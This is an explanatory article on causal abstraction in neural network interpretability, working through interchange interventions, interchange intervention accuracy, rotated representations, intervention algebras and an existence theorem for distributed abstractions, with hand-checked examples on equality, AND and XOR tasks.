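# Proving that a neural network runs an algorithm and finding the interventions that show it

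## Background: what it means to say that a network runs an algorithm

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many numbers that training has adjusted, rather than on instructions that a programmer wrote. The people who train a network can therefore measure how often it is right without knowing how it reaches its answers. The answers alone cannot show how the network reached them, because two systems can agree on every input and still take different steps. For example, adding three numbers from left to right gives the same total as adding them from right to left, but the intermediate sums can differ.

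Researchers who study causal abstraction look inside a network for evidence of which steps it takes. They write down an algorithm that the network might be running and change one of the algorithm's intermediate results. They then make what they believe is the matching change to the network's internal state and compare the two outputs. If the outputs agree across many such changes, the researchers have better evidence that the network runs the algorithm than correct answers alone would provide.

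### A task and a network that solves it

Several of the central papers share an example, a task called hierarchical equality. The input is a row of four objects, x1 to x4, and the right answer is

y = (x1 = x2) = (x3 = x4),

where each equality in brackets is itself True or False. The answer is True if both pairs match, as in (A, A, B, B), and also if neither does, as in (A, B, C, D). It is False if only one pair matches, as in (A, A, B, C). The task comes from psychology. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, trace this version to work by Premack in 1983. Psychologists use it as a test of abstract thought because the solver has to compare two relations, not just two things. Humans and chimpanzees succeed at it; pigeons have not.

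Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, trained small networks on the task. Each object is a list of four numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, so an input is a list of sixteen numbers. The network passes these through a series of layers. A layer is a row of units, here sixteen. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight and adds up the results. Between layers, the network applies a simple non-linear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The number a unit holds is its activation. After training, the weights are fixed, but the activations still change with the input. The last layer gives a probability for True and one for False, and the network's answer is whichever is more probable. The trained networks were right more than 99% of the time.

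Anyone who has the file for such a network can print every weight and activation and follow all the arithmetic. But the arithmetic involves hundreds of multiplications and no explicit test of equality, so following it doesn't settle whether some part of it amounts to comparing x1 with x2.

### Causal models and interventions

To compare a network with an algorithm, researchers put both into one format, the causal model: a set of variables with a rule for each that gives its value from the values of others. Running the model means supplying the inputs and applying the rules in order until every variable has a value. A network fits the format with one variable per unit and the weighted sum as its rule. So does an algorithm for the equality task. Sutter and colleagues consider three:

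- Both equality relations: e1 = (x1 = x2), e2 = (x3 = x4), and then y = (e1 = e2).
- Left equality relation: e1 = (x1 = x2), and then y = (e1 = (x3 = x4)) in a single step.
- Identity of first argument: f = x1, a plain copy, and then y = ((f = x2) = (x3 = x4)) in a single step.

All three compute the same function, so their outputs on ordinary inputs can't tell them apart. They differ in their intermediate values, which an intervention can change. A hard intervention fixes a variable at a chosen value, regardless of what its rule would have given. For example, suppose the algorithm with both equalities receives (A, A, B, B) and we fix e2 at False. The variable e1 is still True by its own rule, but e2 no longer depends on x3 and x4, and y becomes (True = False), which is False. Researchers can do the same to a network by overwriting one or more activations in the middle of a run and letting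 the later layers continue from there.

Setting a variable to False is harder in the network than in the algorithm, because even if some group of units holds the result of comparing x3 with x4, no one knows in advance which activations stand for False. An interchange intervention avoids this problem by taking the activations from another run. The researcher runs the network on one input, called the source, and records the activations at the chosen place. The researcher then runs the network on another input, called the base, and replaces the activations at that place with the recorded ones. Many papers call this activation patching. It is a special case of hard intervention, limited to values that the chosen variable actually takes on some input.

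### One interchange intervention by hand

Let the base input be (A, A, B, B) and the source input be (P, P, Q, R). Without an intervention, all three algorithms return True for the base and False for the source.

In the algorithm that computes both equalities, e1 is True on the source because P equals P. It is already True in the base run, so swapping in the source value changes nothing and the answer remains True. The left-equality algorithm also gives True, for the same reason. In the identity-of-first-argument algorithm, f is P on the source. After f is swapped into the base run, the algorithm compares P with the base's second symbol, A, so the first equality is False. The second pair still matches, so y = (False = True), which is False.

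These procedures agree on every ordinary input but disagree after an intervention. If a researcher believes that some group of units holds the comparison of x1 and x2, and the swap turns the network's answer to False, the belief has failed the test. Checking answers on ordinary inputs could not have shown this, however many of them were correct.

The two algorithms that compute equalities are harder to separate. Swapping e1 cannot distinguish them, because the answer depends on e1, x3 and x4 in the same way in both. But the both-equalities algorithm has a second variable, e2. Swapping in e2 from the same source replaces True with False and changes the answer to False. The left-equality algorithm has no e2, so it gives no prediction for this swap. A network that passes every test for the both-equalities algorithm therefore also passes every test for the left-equality algorithm. The reverse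 does not hold, because a network might compare x3 and x4 only while producing the final answer, with no internal state that represents the result. The both-equalities algorithm also permits a double test, with e1 taken from one source and e2 from another. The answer then depends only on the two sources, not on the symbols in the base.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

Trained networks rarely agree with the algorithm on every intervention, as Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) note in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. Researchers therefore report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts.

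The table below lists eight interventions on a single place in an imaginary network. The third column gives the correct answer for the base without an intervention. The next two columns give the predictions of two hypotheses, that the place holds e1 (the left equality) and that it holds f (the first symbol). The last column gives the network's output after the swap, which is invented for this calculation.

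| Base | Source | Answer with no swap | Prediction if the place holds e1 | Prediction if the place holds f | Network after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B, B | P, P, Q, R | True | True | False | True |
| A, A, B, B | P, Q, R, R | True | False | False | False |
| A, A, B, C | P, P, Q, R | False | False | True | False |
| A, A, B, C | P, Q, R, R | False | True | True | True |
| A, B, C, C | P, P, Q, R | False | True | False | True |
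| A, B, C, C | P, Q, R, R | False | False | False | False |
| A, B, C, D | P, P, Q, R | True | False | True | False |
| A, B, C, D | P, Q, R, R | True | True | True | False |

The network's output matches the left-equality prediction in seven of eight rows, an IIA of 87.5%, and the first-symbol prediction in three, an IIA of 37.5%. On this evidence, the left equality describes what the place holds much better than the first symbol does, though the last row is an exception worth investigating.

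A score of 87.5% should be compared with chance level, which depends on how often the algorithm predicts each output. Suppose the algorithm predicts True in a share p of the interventions, and the network independently answers True in a share q of them. They then agree with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). When the predictions are balanced, p is one half and this probability is one half whatever q is. Chance level on this task is therefore 50%, whether the network always answers True or answers at random. This figure no longer applies when the predictions are unbalanced. If 90% of them were True, a network that always answers True would score 90%, and the score would be no evidence about its internal computation.

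A place that plays no part in the computation also scores 50% in a balanced set. Swapping it has no effect, so a network that solves the task still gives the answers in the third column, which match the left-equality prediction in four of the eight rows. Only the other four rows, where the algorithm predicts that the swap will change the answer, can reveal that the place is idle. The intervention worked out by hand above is the first row of the table and would not have revealed an idle group of units on its own, so the test needs a varied set of bases and sources.

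### From groups of neurons to other ways of dividing a network

The early version of the method looked for an algorithm's variables in sets of neurons. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) state a hypothesis as a causal model, search for an alignment that pairs each intermediate variable with a set of neurons, and test the alignment with interchange interventions. Their example is a network that adds three numbers, perhaps by adding the leftmost two first. A walk-through on the Stanford AI Lab's blog uses the base input (1, 3, 5) and the source input (4, 5, 6). Replacing the base's left sum, 4, with the source's, 9, should change the output from 9 to 14. For a network that adds from the right, like the second pupil, replacing the base's right sum, 8, with the source's, 11, gives 12.

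In the 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues contrast this with probing, an older technique in which researchers train a small separate model to read information off a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. They construct a simple network in which a probe recovers information that has no effect on the output. An interchange intervention on such unused information cannot succeed when the algorithm predicts a changed answer, because the swapped activations must cause the change.

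Their main experiment concerned natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences combined quantifiers, negations and modifiers ("every", "not every", "angry baker"), and they generated the labels with a tree-shaped algorithm that works upwards from words to phrases. On the hardest test, a classifier built on BERT, a pretrained language model, scored 88%, while one built on an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sentence word by word, scored 46%. Interchange interventions showed that the BERT model partly realised the algorithm's causal structure, but revealed no such structure in the LSTM model. Both networks scored over 99% on their training examples, so their behaviour on those examples would not have revealed the difference.

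The weak point was the search for an alignment. Any set of neurons might be the right partner for a variable, and the group's blog post calls the resulting number of hypotheses "astronomically large". There was also no good reason to expect variables to sit in separate sets of neurons in the first place. Geiger and colleagues showed in 2023 how badly that assumption can mislead, with a network small enough to check by hand. It computes "x1 and x2" for inputs coded as 0 or 1:

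h1 = 0.94 x1 − 0.34 x2
h2 = 0.34 x1 + 0.94 x2
output = h1 + h2 − 1.8, read as True if it is above zero.

The input (1, 1) gives 0.08 and the other three inputs give negative numbers, so the network is correct on all four. Suppose that h1 stands for the first input and h2 for the second. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping the first input should then make the answer True. In the network, the swap raises h1 from −0.34 to 0.60 and leaves h2 at 0.94. The output is −0.26, which is False, so the hypothesis fails. However, h1 and h2 are x1 and x2 rotated by 20 degrees. If the researcher rotates them back, swaps one of the recovered coordinates and rotates the result forward again, every intervention gives the output the algorithm predicts. The network therefore does run the algorithm, but it represents each input across both neurons rather than in a single one.

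A failed search is thus ambiguous, because the network may lack the structure or the researcher may have divided it up in the wrong way. A proof that suitable interventions exist shows that some division of the network's states makes every swap produce the output the algorithm predicts. To find those interventions, a researcher must also specify a division that they can apply to the actual network and that still works on inputs not used to find it. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under five assumptions, suitable interventions exist for any algorithm that computes the network's function. They also trained flexible maps to find the interventions in their equality networks. IIA came close to 100% for both algorithms that compute equalities but stayed at about 50% for identity of first argument.

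## Modular interventions and the right to redraw a network's variables

In the small network that computes "x1 and x2" from rotated inputs, overwriting the first neuron was the wrong way to change the first input. Reversing the rotation shows why:

x1 = 0.94 h1 + 0.34 h2
x2 = −0.34 h1 + 0.94 h2

The recovered value of each input depends on both neurons. In the swap that failed, raising h1 from −0.34 to 0.60 moved the recovered x1 from 0 to 0.88 and the recovered x2 from 1 to 0.68. The researcher wanted to change only x1 but changed x2 as well, and left the network in a state that no input produces. To set x1 to 1 and leave x2 at 1, the researcher has to overwrite both neurons, with 0.60 and 1.28.

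Networks that learn by gradient descent, which makes many small corrections to the weights, tend to develop this kind of shared, overlapping code in their middle layers. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe this as a key lesson of connectionism, the neural network research of the 1980s. It also happened with hierarchical equality, where Geiger and his co-authors could not match the two equalities to sets of neurons in a trained network but could find them by rotating a hidden layer.

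The existing theory of causal abstraction could not represent such quantities, because it built each variable of the simpler model from its own separate set of low-level variables. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues removed this restriction in *Causal Abstraction* (2023; final version in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2025). They first allowed many kinds of intervention besides fixing a variable, then identified which collections of interventions are orderly enough to define variables of their own.

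### Interventionals and the two laws

Suppose a causal model has two variables, X and Y, where X is a digit from 0 to 9 and Y follows the rule Y = (X > 5). A hard intervention on Y replaces its rule with a constant, such as True. A soft intervention replaces it with another rule chosen in advance, such as Y = (X ≤ 5). An interventional can do either, and it can also build the new rule from the old one, for example by negating the result of whatever rule Y has. In general, an interventional is any operation that turns one causal model into another over the same variables, so it may rewrite several rules at once.

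In this model, negating Y's rule once has the same effect as installing Y = (X ≤ 5). But negating the rule a second time restores the original model, while installing Y = (X ≤ 5) a second time changes nothing.

Interventionals can also leave a model with no solution. Suppose one negates Y's rule and also sets X to 6 when Y is True and to 0 when Y is False. Under the negated rule, an X of 6 makes Y False and an X of 0 makes Y True, so no values of X and Y satisfy both rules. If researchers could use any interventional, they would have no reason to think that each one isolates a component of the system.

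Hard interventions are better behaved. Write x for the operation of fixing X at the value x, and x ∘ y for fixing X at x and then Y at y. Two laws hold:

- For different variables X and Y, x ∘ y = y ∘ x. The order makes no difference.
- For two values x and x′ of the same variable, x ∘ x′ = x′. The later intervention overrides the earlier one.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues call a set of operations an intervention algebra if its operations can be matched one-to-one with the hard interventions on some set of variables, in a way that preserves the result of combining them. Negating Y's rule can't belong to such a set, because doing it twice differs from doing it once.

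Their example of interventionals that do form an algebra uses the digits of a whole number. Suppose X's rule yields 4,217. One interventional keeps the rule but changes the tens digit of the result to 9, giving 4,297. Another changes the hundreds digit to 0. Performing both gives 4,097 in either order, and a later change of the tens digit to 5 overrides the 9. None of these operations fixes X, since the other digits still come from its old rule. Yet together they behave exactly like hard interventions on a different set of variables, the separate digits, so whether X counts as one variable or several depends on the set of operations.

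### What the representation theorems give

Two theorems generalize this. Theorem 20 starts with a list of operations divided into families, where two operations belong to the same family if the later one should override the earlier. Take every finite sequence of these operations, and count two sequences as equal exactly when the two laws turn one into the other. By the theorem, the result is an intervention algebra in which each family is a variable and the operations in that family are its values.

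The proof reduces every sequence to a standard form. It first deletes each operation that is followed later by another from the same family, then sorts the rest by a fixed order of the families. For example, "tens to 9, hundreds to 0, tens to 5" becomes "hundreds to 0, tens to 5". This result has at most one value for each variable, so it is a hard intervention on the digits. Two sequences are equal under the laws exactly when they reduce to the same standard form. The two laws therefore fully describe how hard interventions combine.

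By Theorem 21, any set of soft interventions that each replace the rule of a single variable also forms an intervention algebra, once we add everything that results from performing several in a row. The values of the new variables are whole rules. For Y above, the constant True and the rule Y = (X ≤ 5) would be two values of one new variable.

Both theorems guarantee variables once someone has a modular set of operations, but neither provides a way to find that set. We could find one for the digits because we know how decimal notation works. For a trained network, nobody knows in advance which combined changes to its activations will leave the other quantities unchanged. Theorem 21 doesn't cover the rotated network either, because changing x1 there means changing two neurons together, by amounts that depend on their current values.

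### Translation

Another way to get a modular set is to choose the new variables first. A translation τ is a one-to-one re-description of a system's states in new variables, so no information is lost. The rules of the translated model follow from the old ones. To find the rule for a new variable, we convert a state back to the old variables, apply all the old rules, convert the result forward again and read off that variable. In symbols, if F applies all the old rules at once, the rule takes the state v to the new variable's part of τ(F(τ⁻¹(v))).

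The translation also determines the interventions. We fix a new variable by applying the old rules, translating the result, overwriting the chosen variable and translating back. In the old model this is an interventional, and it often changes many rules. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that the interventionals obtained this way always form an intervention algebra. In the rotated network, τ is the reverse rotation, and fixing x1 at 1 is the operation that put 0.60 and 1.28 into the two neurons. When the replacement value comes from a run on another input, Geiger and colleagues call this a distributed interchange intervention.

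A researcher who has a translation τ also has a modular set of operations, so the search for operations becomes a search for τ. Agreement with an algorithm can guide that search, but modularity alone can't, because every one-to-one re-description satisfies modularity.

The standard for agreement is a condition called exact transformation. Let L be the low-level system, such as a network, and H the simpler model. One map, τ, takes states of L to states of H. Another, ω, takes interventions on L to interventions on H. The condition is

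τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every permitted intervention i on L, where Run gives the values of all the variables and L_i is the system after the intervention. Running the altered network and then translating the result must give the same thing as translating the intervention and then running the altered algorithm. Every state and every permitted intervention of H needs at least one counterpart in L. The reverse is not required, so some network states may have no meaning in the algorithm. The condition concerns all the variables of H, including the intermediate ones. Interchange intervention accuracy is less strict, because it compares only the outputs.

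Rubenstein and colleagues introduced exact transformation in 2017 for hard interventions. According to Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, the 2017 definition required only that some suitable ω exist, whereas theirs applies to a particular pair of maps and allows interventionals, as long as these form intervention algebras. Every translation satisfies their definition. However, the translated model is as detailed as the original, so a network with thousands of units still has thousands of variables after a rotation. To get an algorithm with two or three variables, the researcher also has to discard detail.

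### Constructive abstraction and abstraction under translation

A constructive abstraction discards detail by grouping variables. The researcher assigns each variable of the simpler model its own non-overlapping set of low-level variables, and may leave some low-level variables out. For each set, a map sends combinations of low-level values to values of the simpler variable. The simpler model is a constructive abstraction if these maps satisfy the condition above for hard interventions on whole sets. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that any such grouping can be broken down into three steps: ignoring some variables, merging others into sets, and merging some of the values that each set can take.

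Grouping, unlike translation, can fail. In one of their examples, X is 0 or 1 and Y = X + 2. Suppose a researcher merges the two values of X into one but keeps both values of Y. Fixing X at 0 gives Y = 2 and fixing it at 1 gives Y = 3, but the two become the same intervention in the simpler model, so no rule for Y can be right for both.

The idea of building abstractions by grouping variables dates back at least to Iwasaki and Simon in 1994. Beckers and Halpern defined constructive abstraction explicitly in 2019, and gave examples of exact transformations that are not constructive abstractions, even when only hard interventions are allowed. They required the maps to assign a meaning to every combination of low-level values. Geiger and his co-authors drop that requirement, which matters even for a network of thirteen variables.

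A model H is an abstraction under translation of L if H is a constructive abstraction of some translation of L. The researcher may first redraw L's variables, as the rotation does, and then group the new variables.

### A network in which grouping is enough

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate constructive abstraction with a network that they built by hand, rather than by training, to solve hierarchical equality when each input is 0 or 1. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each and one output unit, thirteen variables in all. Every unit after the inputs, including the output unit, turns negative sums into zero, an operation known as ReLU. The weights are:

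```
      1  −1   0   0           1  −1   1   0              1
W1 = −1   1   0   0     W2 =  1  −1   1   0     W3 =     1
      0   0   1  −1          −1   1   0   1          −0.99
      0   0  −1   1          −1   1   0   1          −0.99
```

Each column holds the weights that lead into one unit. The first hidden layer therefore computes

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2), h2 = max(0, x2 − x1), h3 = max(0, x3 − x4), h4 = max(0, x4 − x3).

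At most one of h1 and h2 is above zero, and their sum, a = h1 + h2, is the distance between x1 and x2. Likewise, b = h3 + h4 is the distance between x3 and x4. The second layer holds max(0, a − b), max(0, b − a), a and b. The output unit adds the first two values, subtracts 0.99a and 0.99b, and replaces a negative result with zero to give z. The answer is True if z is 0 and False if it is larger.

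(The published matrix lacks the minus signs on 0.99. They are present in the formula for a larger version of the network in *Causal Abstraction*, and without them two unequal pairs would give 1.98 and the wrong answer.)

| Input | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | z | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | True |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | False |
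| 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | False |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | True |

We can find the both-equalities algorithm here by assigning e1 to the pair of units h1 and h2, assigning e2 to the pair h3 and h4, and ignoring the second hidden layer. e1 is True when h1 equals h2, which on actual inputs happens only when both are zero. The same is true of e2 with h3 and h4.

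With (1, 1, 1, 0) as the base and (0, 1, 1, 1) as the source, swapping in the source's values of h1 and h2 makes the first hidden layer 0, 1, 1, 0. Both a and b are then 1, so z is 0 and the network outputs True. This state translates to e1 False, e2 False and y True. The other route is to translate the intervention first, which gives "fix e1 at False", and then run the algorithm. Since x3 and x4 are still unequal, e2 is False and y = (False = False), which is True, so both routes give the same state.

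They agree for every swap of this kind. The rest of the network depends on the first two hidden units only through a, and on the other two only through b. With inputs of 0 and 1, each of these sums is 0 or 1, so the four rows of the table cover all the combinations. The larger version has three possible shapes in each of four positions, so it has 81 inputs, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues checked the match with code. When both equalities take their values from other inputs, there are 81 × 81 × 81 = 531,441 interventions.

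The agreement depends on defining the map only for values that inputs can produce, which leaves some states without a meaning. No input makes h1 and h2 both positive, but an intervention can set both to 1 on an input where x3 equals x4. Since h1 equals h2, the formula for e1 would give True, and so would the algorithm. But a is now 2 and b is 0, so z is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02 and the network outputs False. The agreement also depends on which inputs are allowed. The network runs the algorithm on zeros and ones, but it does not compute the right function on arbitrary numbers. On (0, 1, 0, 0.001), for example, both pairs are unequal and the right answer is True, but z is about 0.008 and the network outputs False.

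A translation can't recover a difference between inputs that an earlier layer has erased, so some algorithms can't be found in this hidden layer however a researcher redraws its variables. For example, the inputs (0, 0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both set all four units of the first hidden layer to zero. Since x1 differs between these inputs, no function of those units can return it, and the layer can't represent the variable f = x1 from the identity-of-first-argument algorithm.

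### A circuit that needs its rules rewritten

A second example from Geiger, Harding and Icard is harder to judge. It is a circuit, M*, with inputs x1 to x4 that are each 0 or 1, two intermediate variables and an output:

d1 = (x1 = x2)
d2 = ((x1 = x2) = (x3 = x4))
output = d2

M* computes the whole answer in one step, stores it in d2 and copies it to the output. It also stores the comparison of the first pair in d1, which nothing else reads. No variable in M* holds the comparison of x3 with x4.

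Even so, the circuit translates exactly into the both-equalities algorithm. The translation keeps the inputs and the output as they are and sets e1 = d1 and e2 = (d1 = d2). It is one-to-one because d1 and d2 can be recovered as d1 = e1 and d2 = (e1 = e2). When the circuit runs undisturbed, e2 is True exactly when x3 equals x4. If x1 equals x2, then d1 is True and d2 is the result of comparing x3 with x4, so e2 equals that result. If x1 differs from x2, then d1 is False and d2 is the opposite of that result, so e2 is the opposite of d2 and again equals the result.

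The difference shows up under intervention. In the algorithm, setting e1 to False replaces one rule with a constant and leaves e2 alone. In M*, e2 depends on d1 as well as d2, so changing d1 disturbs it unless d2 changes too. The operation on M* that corresponds to setting e1 to False rewrites two rules:

d1 = False
d2 = (False = (x3 = x4))

The second rule makes d2 True when x3 and x4 differ. To set e1 to True instead, the researcher puts True in both places, and d2 becomes simply (x3 = x4). (The published example gives this second pair of rules for the value 0, but they belong to the value 1.)

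On the input (1, 1, 1, 0), the algorithm sets e1 to True, e2 to False and the answer to False. If e1 is changed to False, the algorithm predicts that e2 stays False and the answer becomes True. The table compares two ways of changing e1 to False in M*.

| Operation on M* | d1 | d2 | Output | e1 after translation | e2 after translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | True | False | False | True | False |
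| Fix d1 at False | False | False | False | False | True |
| Rewrite both rules | False | True | True | False | False |

Fixing d1 alone changes both e1 and e2 and leaves the output unchanged, so it fails as an intervention on e1. The same fault appeared when the researcher overwrote a single neuron in the rotated network. Rewriting both rules gives every variable the value the algorithm predicts.

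Replacement rules fixed in advance are still not quite enough, as Geiger, Harding and Icard point out. Suppose the researcher has already set e2 to False and now wants to set e1 to False too. With both settings, the algorithm outputs True on every input. But the rule d2 = (False = (x3 = x4)) would overwrite the earlier setting of e2, and the circuit would output False on (1, 1, 0, 0). The correct operation uses the rules M* has at the time. It computes the current e2 by comparing d1 with d2, then sets d1 to False and d2 to (False = e2). Since e2 is already False, d2 becomes True on every input. The two settings then give the same result in either order, as the first law requires. This is why the definition of an interventional lets the new rules depend on the old ones.

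### Whether M* runs the both-equalities algorithm

Geiger, Harding and Icard propose a principle they call "No Computation without Abstraction": a system implements a computational model only if that model is an abstraction under translation of the system. M* meets this condition for the both-equalities algorithm. The principle makes this condition necessary but leaves open whether it is sufficient.

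The case for saying yes is that M* can be controlled through the algorithm's variables. For every question of the form "what would the answer be if e1 were False?", there is an operation on M* whose effect the algorithm predicts, and these operations combine in the same orderly way as hard interventions. On an interventionist view, explaining a result means knowing what would change it and how, and someone who has the algorithm and the translation knows this about M* for each of the algorithm's variables. Even the claim that M* registers whether x1 equals x2 has a definite meaning, which is that on an input where they are equal, setting e1 to True doesn't change the circuit's behaviour, and setting it to False changes the output as the algorithm predicts. The three philosophers are inclined to accept abstraction under translation as an account of implementation, though they add that a true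 claim of implementation may explain little.

Consistency is another argument for M*. In the rotated network, changing one input's coordinate also meant changing two neurons at once, and redrawing the variables there looked like a harmless correction for tilted axes. Anyone who accepts that redrawing but rejects the one for M* has to explain how the two cases differ.

One candidate is how the system uses the redrawn variables. The rotated network computes its output from both h1 and h2, the neurons that carry the recovered inputs. In M*, e2 is the result of comparing d1 with d2, but no step of the circuit makes that comparison, which happens only in the researcher's translation. Geiger, Harding and Icard grant that if an agent solved the task by the method of M*, we might not want to explain its success by saying that it represents whether the second pair match.

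Deleting d1 makes the difficulty plainer. The output of M* never depends on d1, so the smaller circuit gives the same answers as M* and computes them the same way. But it has only six two-valued variables, and so 64 possible states, while the both-equalities algorithm has seven variables and 128 states. A constructive abstraction needs at least one low-level state for each high-level state, and a translation can't add states. The algorithm is therefore an abstraction of M* under translation but not of the smaller circuit, even though the two circuits differ only in a variable that never affects the output.

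A defender can correctly reply that deleting d1 removes the means of setting e1 and e2 separately. This shows that abstraction under translation measures which manipulations a system permits once we have the right map. For M*, this differs from the steps the circuit takes to reach its answers when nobody intervenes. The problem extends beyond this one contrived circuit, since the theorem of Sutter and colleagues also places no limit on the translation.

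## An existence theorem, its assumptions and its proof

The circuit M* never compares x3 with x4 on its own, yet a suitable translation turns it into an algorithm that does. Sutter and colleagues generalized this example by proving that if an algorithm A and a neural network N satisfy five assumptions, then A is an input-restricted distributed abstraction of N (Theorem 1). The assumptions require N to be large enough and to give the same answers as A, but not to compute them in a similar way.

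"Input-restricted distributed abstraction" is a specific form of abstraction under translation. Each hidden layer has its own alignment map, which converts the layer's n activations into n new coordinates. The map is one-to-one and covers every possible state. Each variable of A that belongs to the layer gets one or more coordinates of its own, and some coordinates are left over. The inputs and outputs keep their original form. Researchers may set a coordinate only to values it takes in some run of the network, including runs with interventions in earlier layers.

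Within that limit, the theorem guarantees that after any permitted intervention, or several at once, the coordinates and the answer translate exactly into the values A gives. This is a stronger result than perfect interchange intervention accuracy would establish.

### The construction on a network with two hidden neurons

The idea of the proof fits into a network small enough to check by hand. The task is a XOR b, whose answer is 1 if exactly one of the inputs a and b is 1, and 0 otherwise. This network solves it:

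h1 = max(0, a + 2b)
h2 = max(0, a + b − 1)
answer = 1 if h1 − 3h2 > 0.5, otherwise 0.

Here are two algorithms for the same task:

- The copying algorithm stores v = a and then computes y = v XOR b.
- The AND algorithm stores v = a AND b and then computes y = (a OR b) AND NOT v.

We want to replace h1 and h2 with two new coordinates, v and r, where v holds the algorithm's variable and r numbers the four inputs from 1 to 4. For the copying algorithm, the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) get the coordinates (0, 1), (0, 2), (1, 3) and (1, 4).

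The two values of v and four values of r make eight combinations, but ordinary runs produce only four. The other four arise when a researcher swaps v. For example, with (0, 0) as the base input and (1, 1) as the source input, r stays at 1 and v becomes 1, a new combination. The copying algorithm's answer is then 1 XOR 0 = 1, so we need a pair of activations that no input produces and for which the network outputs 1. The pair (4, 0) works, because 4 − 0 is more than 0.5. We assign it the coordinates v = 1 and r = 1, and the swap now gives the right answer.

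The table does the same for every input and both algorithms. "Changed v" means that v takes the value it does not have on that input.

| Input a, b | Activations | Copying: v | Answer with changed v | State we assign | AND: v | Answer with changed v | State we assign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | (4, 0) | 0 | 0 | (0, 1) |
| 0, 1 | (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | (0, 2) |
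| 1, 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | (0, 2) | 0 | 0 | (0, 3) |
| 1, 1 | (3, 1) | 1 | 1 | (5, 0) | 1 | 1 | (4, 0) |

In the first swap, with (0, 0) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, the copying algorithm outputs 1 and the AND algorithm outputs 0. The network matches both, without contradiction, because "set v to 1" is a different operation on the neurons under each map. The swap puts the network at (4, 0) under the copying map, where it outputs 1, and at (0, 1) under the AND map, where it outputs 0.

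An alignment map also needs coordinates for every other point in the plane. Most points can keep their activations as coordinates, so (7.2, 3) stays (7.2, 3). In the copying map, six points can't, because their activations are already the coordinates of a state. For example, the state with activations (4, 0) has the coordinates (1, 1), so the point with activations (1, 1) gets the unused coordinates (4, 0) instead. The finished map moves 14 points and leaves the rest of the plane where it was.

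Sutter and colleagues use the same rule to define the rest of their map, following the chain of displaced states back until they reach free coordinates. If there are infinitely many states, this chain may never end. This gap in the proof is easy to fix because removing a countable set of points from the activation space leaves as many points as before, so some one-to-one matching between the remaining points and the remaining coordinates always exists.

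### What the assumptions do and whether real networks meet them

The inputs must be countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on without leaving any out. The states that inputs and permitted interventions can produce are then countable too, but a layer's activation space has uncountably many points, so the construction never runs out of unused states. Texts satisfy the assumption because there are finitely many of each length. Digital images of a given size do too, because each pixel has finitely many possible values. The hierarchical equality task, as a mathematical problem, does not satisfy it because its inputs are arbitrary real numbers.

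Every hidden layer must also be injective, meaning that two different inputs never produce the same activations. In the XOR network, injectivity lets r record which input the network received. The hand-built network for hierarchical equality fails this assumption, so no translation could find a copy of x1 in its first hidden layer.

ReLU makes such collisions easy to produce. If a network has as many units in its first hidden layer as it has input numbers, and one of those units has a negative value before ReLU on some input, we can usually alter the input slightly so that only that unit's value changes and it stays negative. ReLU turns both the old and new values into zero, so every later layer receives identical numbers.

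Sutter and colleagues looked for collisions in a trained equality network. They drew 1,280,000 random inputs, repeated this with ten random seeds, and found none. This is weak evidence that there are none in the whole input space, since two random inputs would collide only if they agreed exactly on every unit that ReLU leaves positive. But the theorem needs injectivity only on the inputs it is applied to, and the test establishes that for the inputs they drew. The smallest distance was about 0.085 between inputs and about 0.0003 between states in the third hidden layer, so only small differences between states in that layer identify which input ran.

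Injectivity is easier to establish for transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random initial weights is injective in every layer with probability one. They fix two inputs and all the weights but one. The states produced by these inputs can then coincide only if the remaining weight has one exact value, and a weight drawn from a continuous range has probability zero of taking that value. Because there are only countably many pairs of inputs, the probability that at least one pair collides is also zero.

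Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that training almost surely doesn't undo this. They consider the distance between the states of two prompts as a function of the weights. If all the network's components are analytic (a strong form of smoothness), this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume. They rule out the first possibility with one choice of weights that gives the two prompts different states. They also show that a step of gradient descent cannot map a region with positive volume into a set with none, so the network almost surely remains injective after any finite number of steps.

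The result covers prompts up to a fixed maximum length and step sizes between 0 and 1. It concerns the state at the last token, from which a language model predicts the next word or word fragment. Sutter and colleagues had only conjectured injectivity at that position. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in billions of comparisons on six language models. Their proof allows smooth activation functions such as GELU but not ReLU, which has a corner at zero. They also note that quantization, the rounding of numbers to a coarser scale, can create collisions.

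Rounding is a problem for the whole theorem because its proof treats activations as real numbers with unlimited digits. The general proof gives every state its own value on every coordinate, but a number stored in 32 bits has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so one such coordinate can distinguish at most that many states. No test set comes near that limit, but there are far more possible sentences. On an actual computer, the theorem can therefore be relied on for a list of inputs of ordinary size, but not for every input the network could receive.

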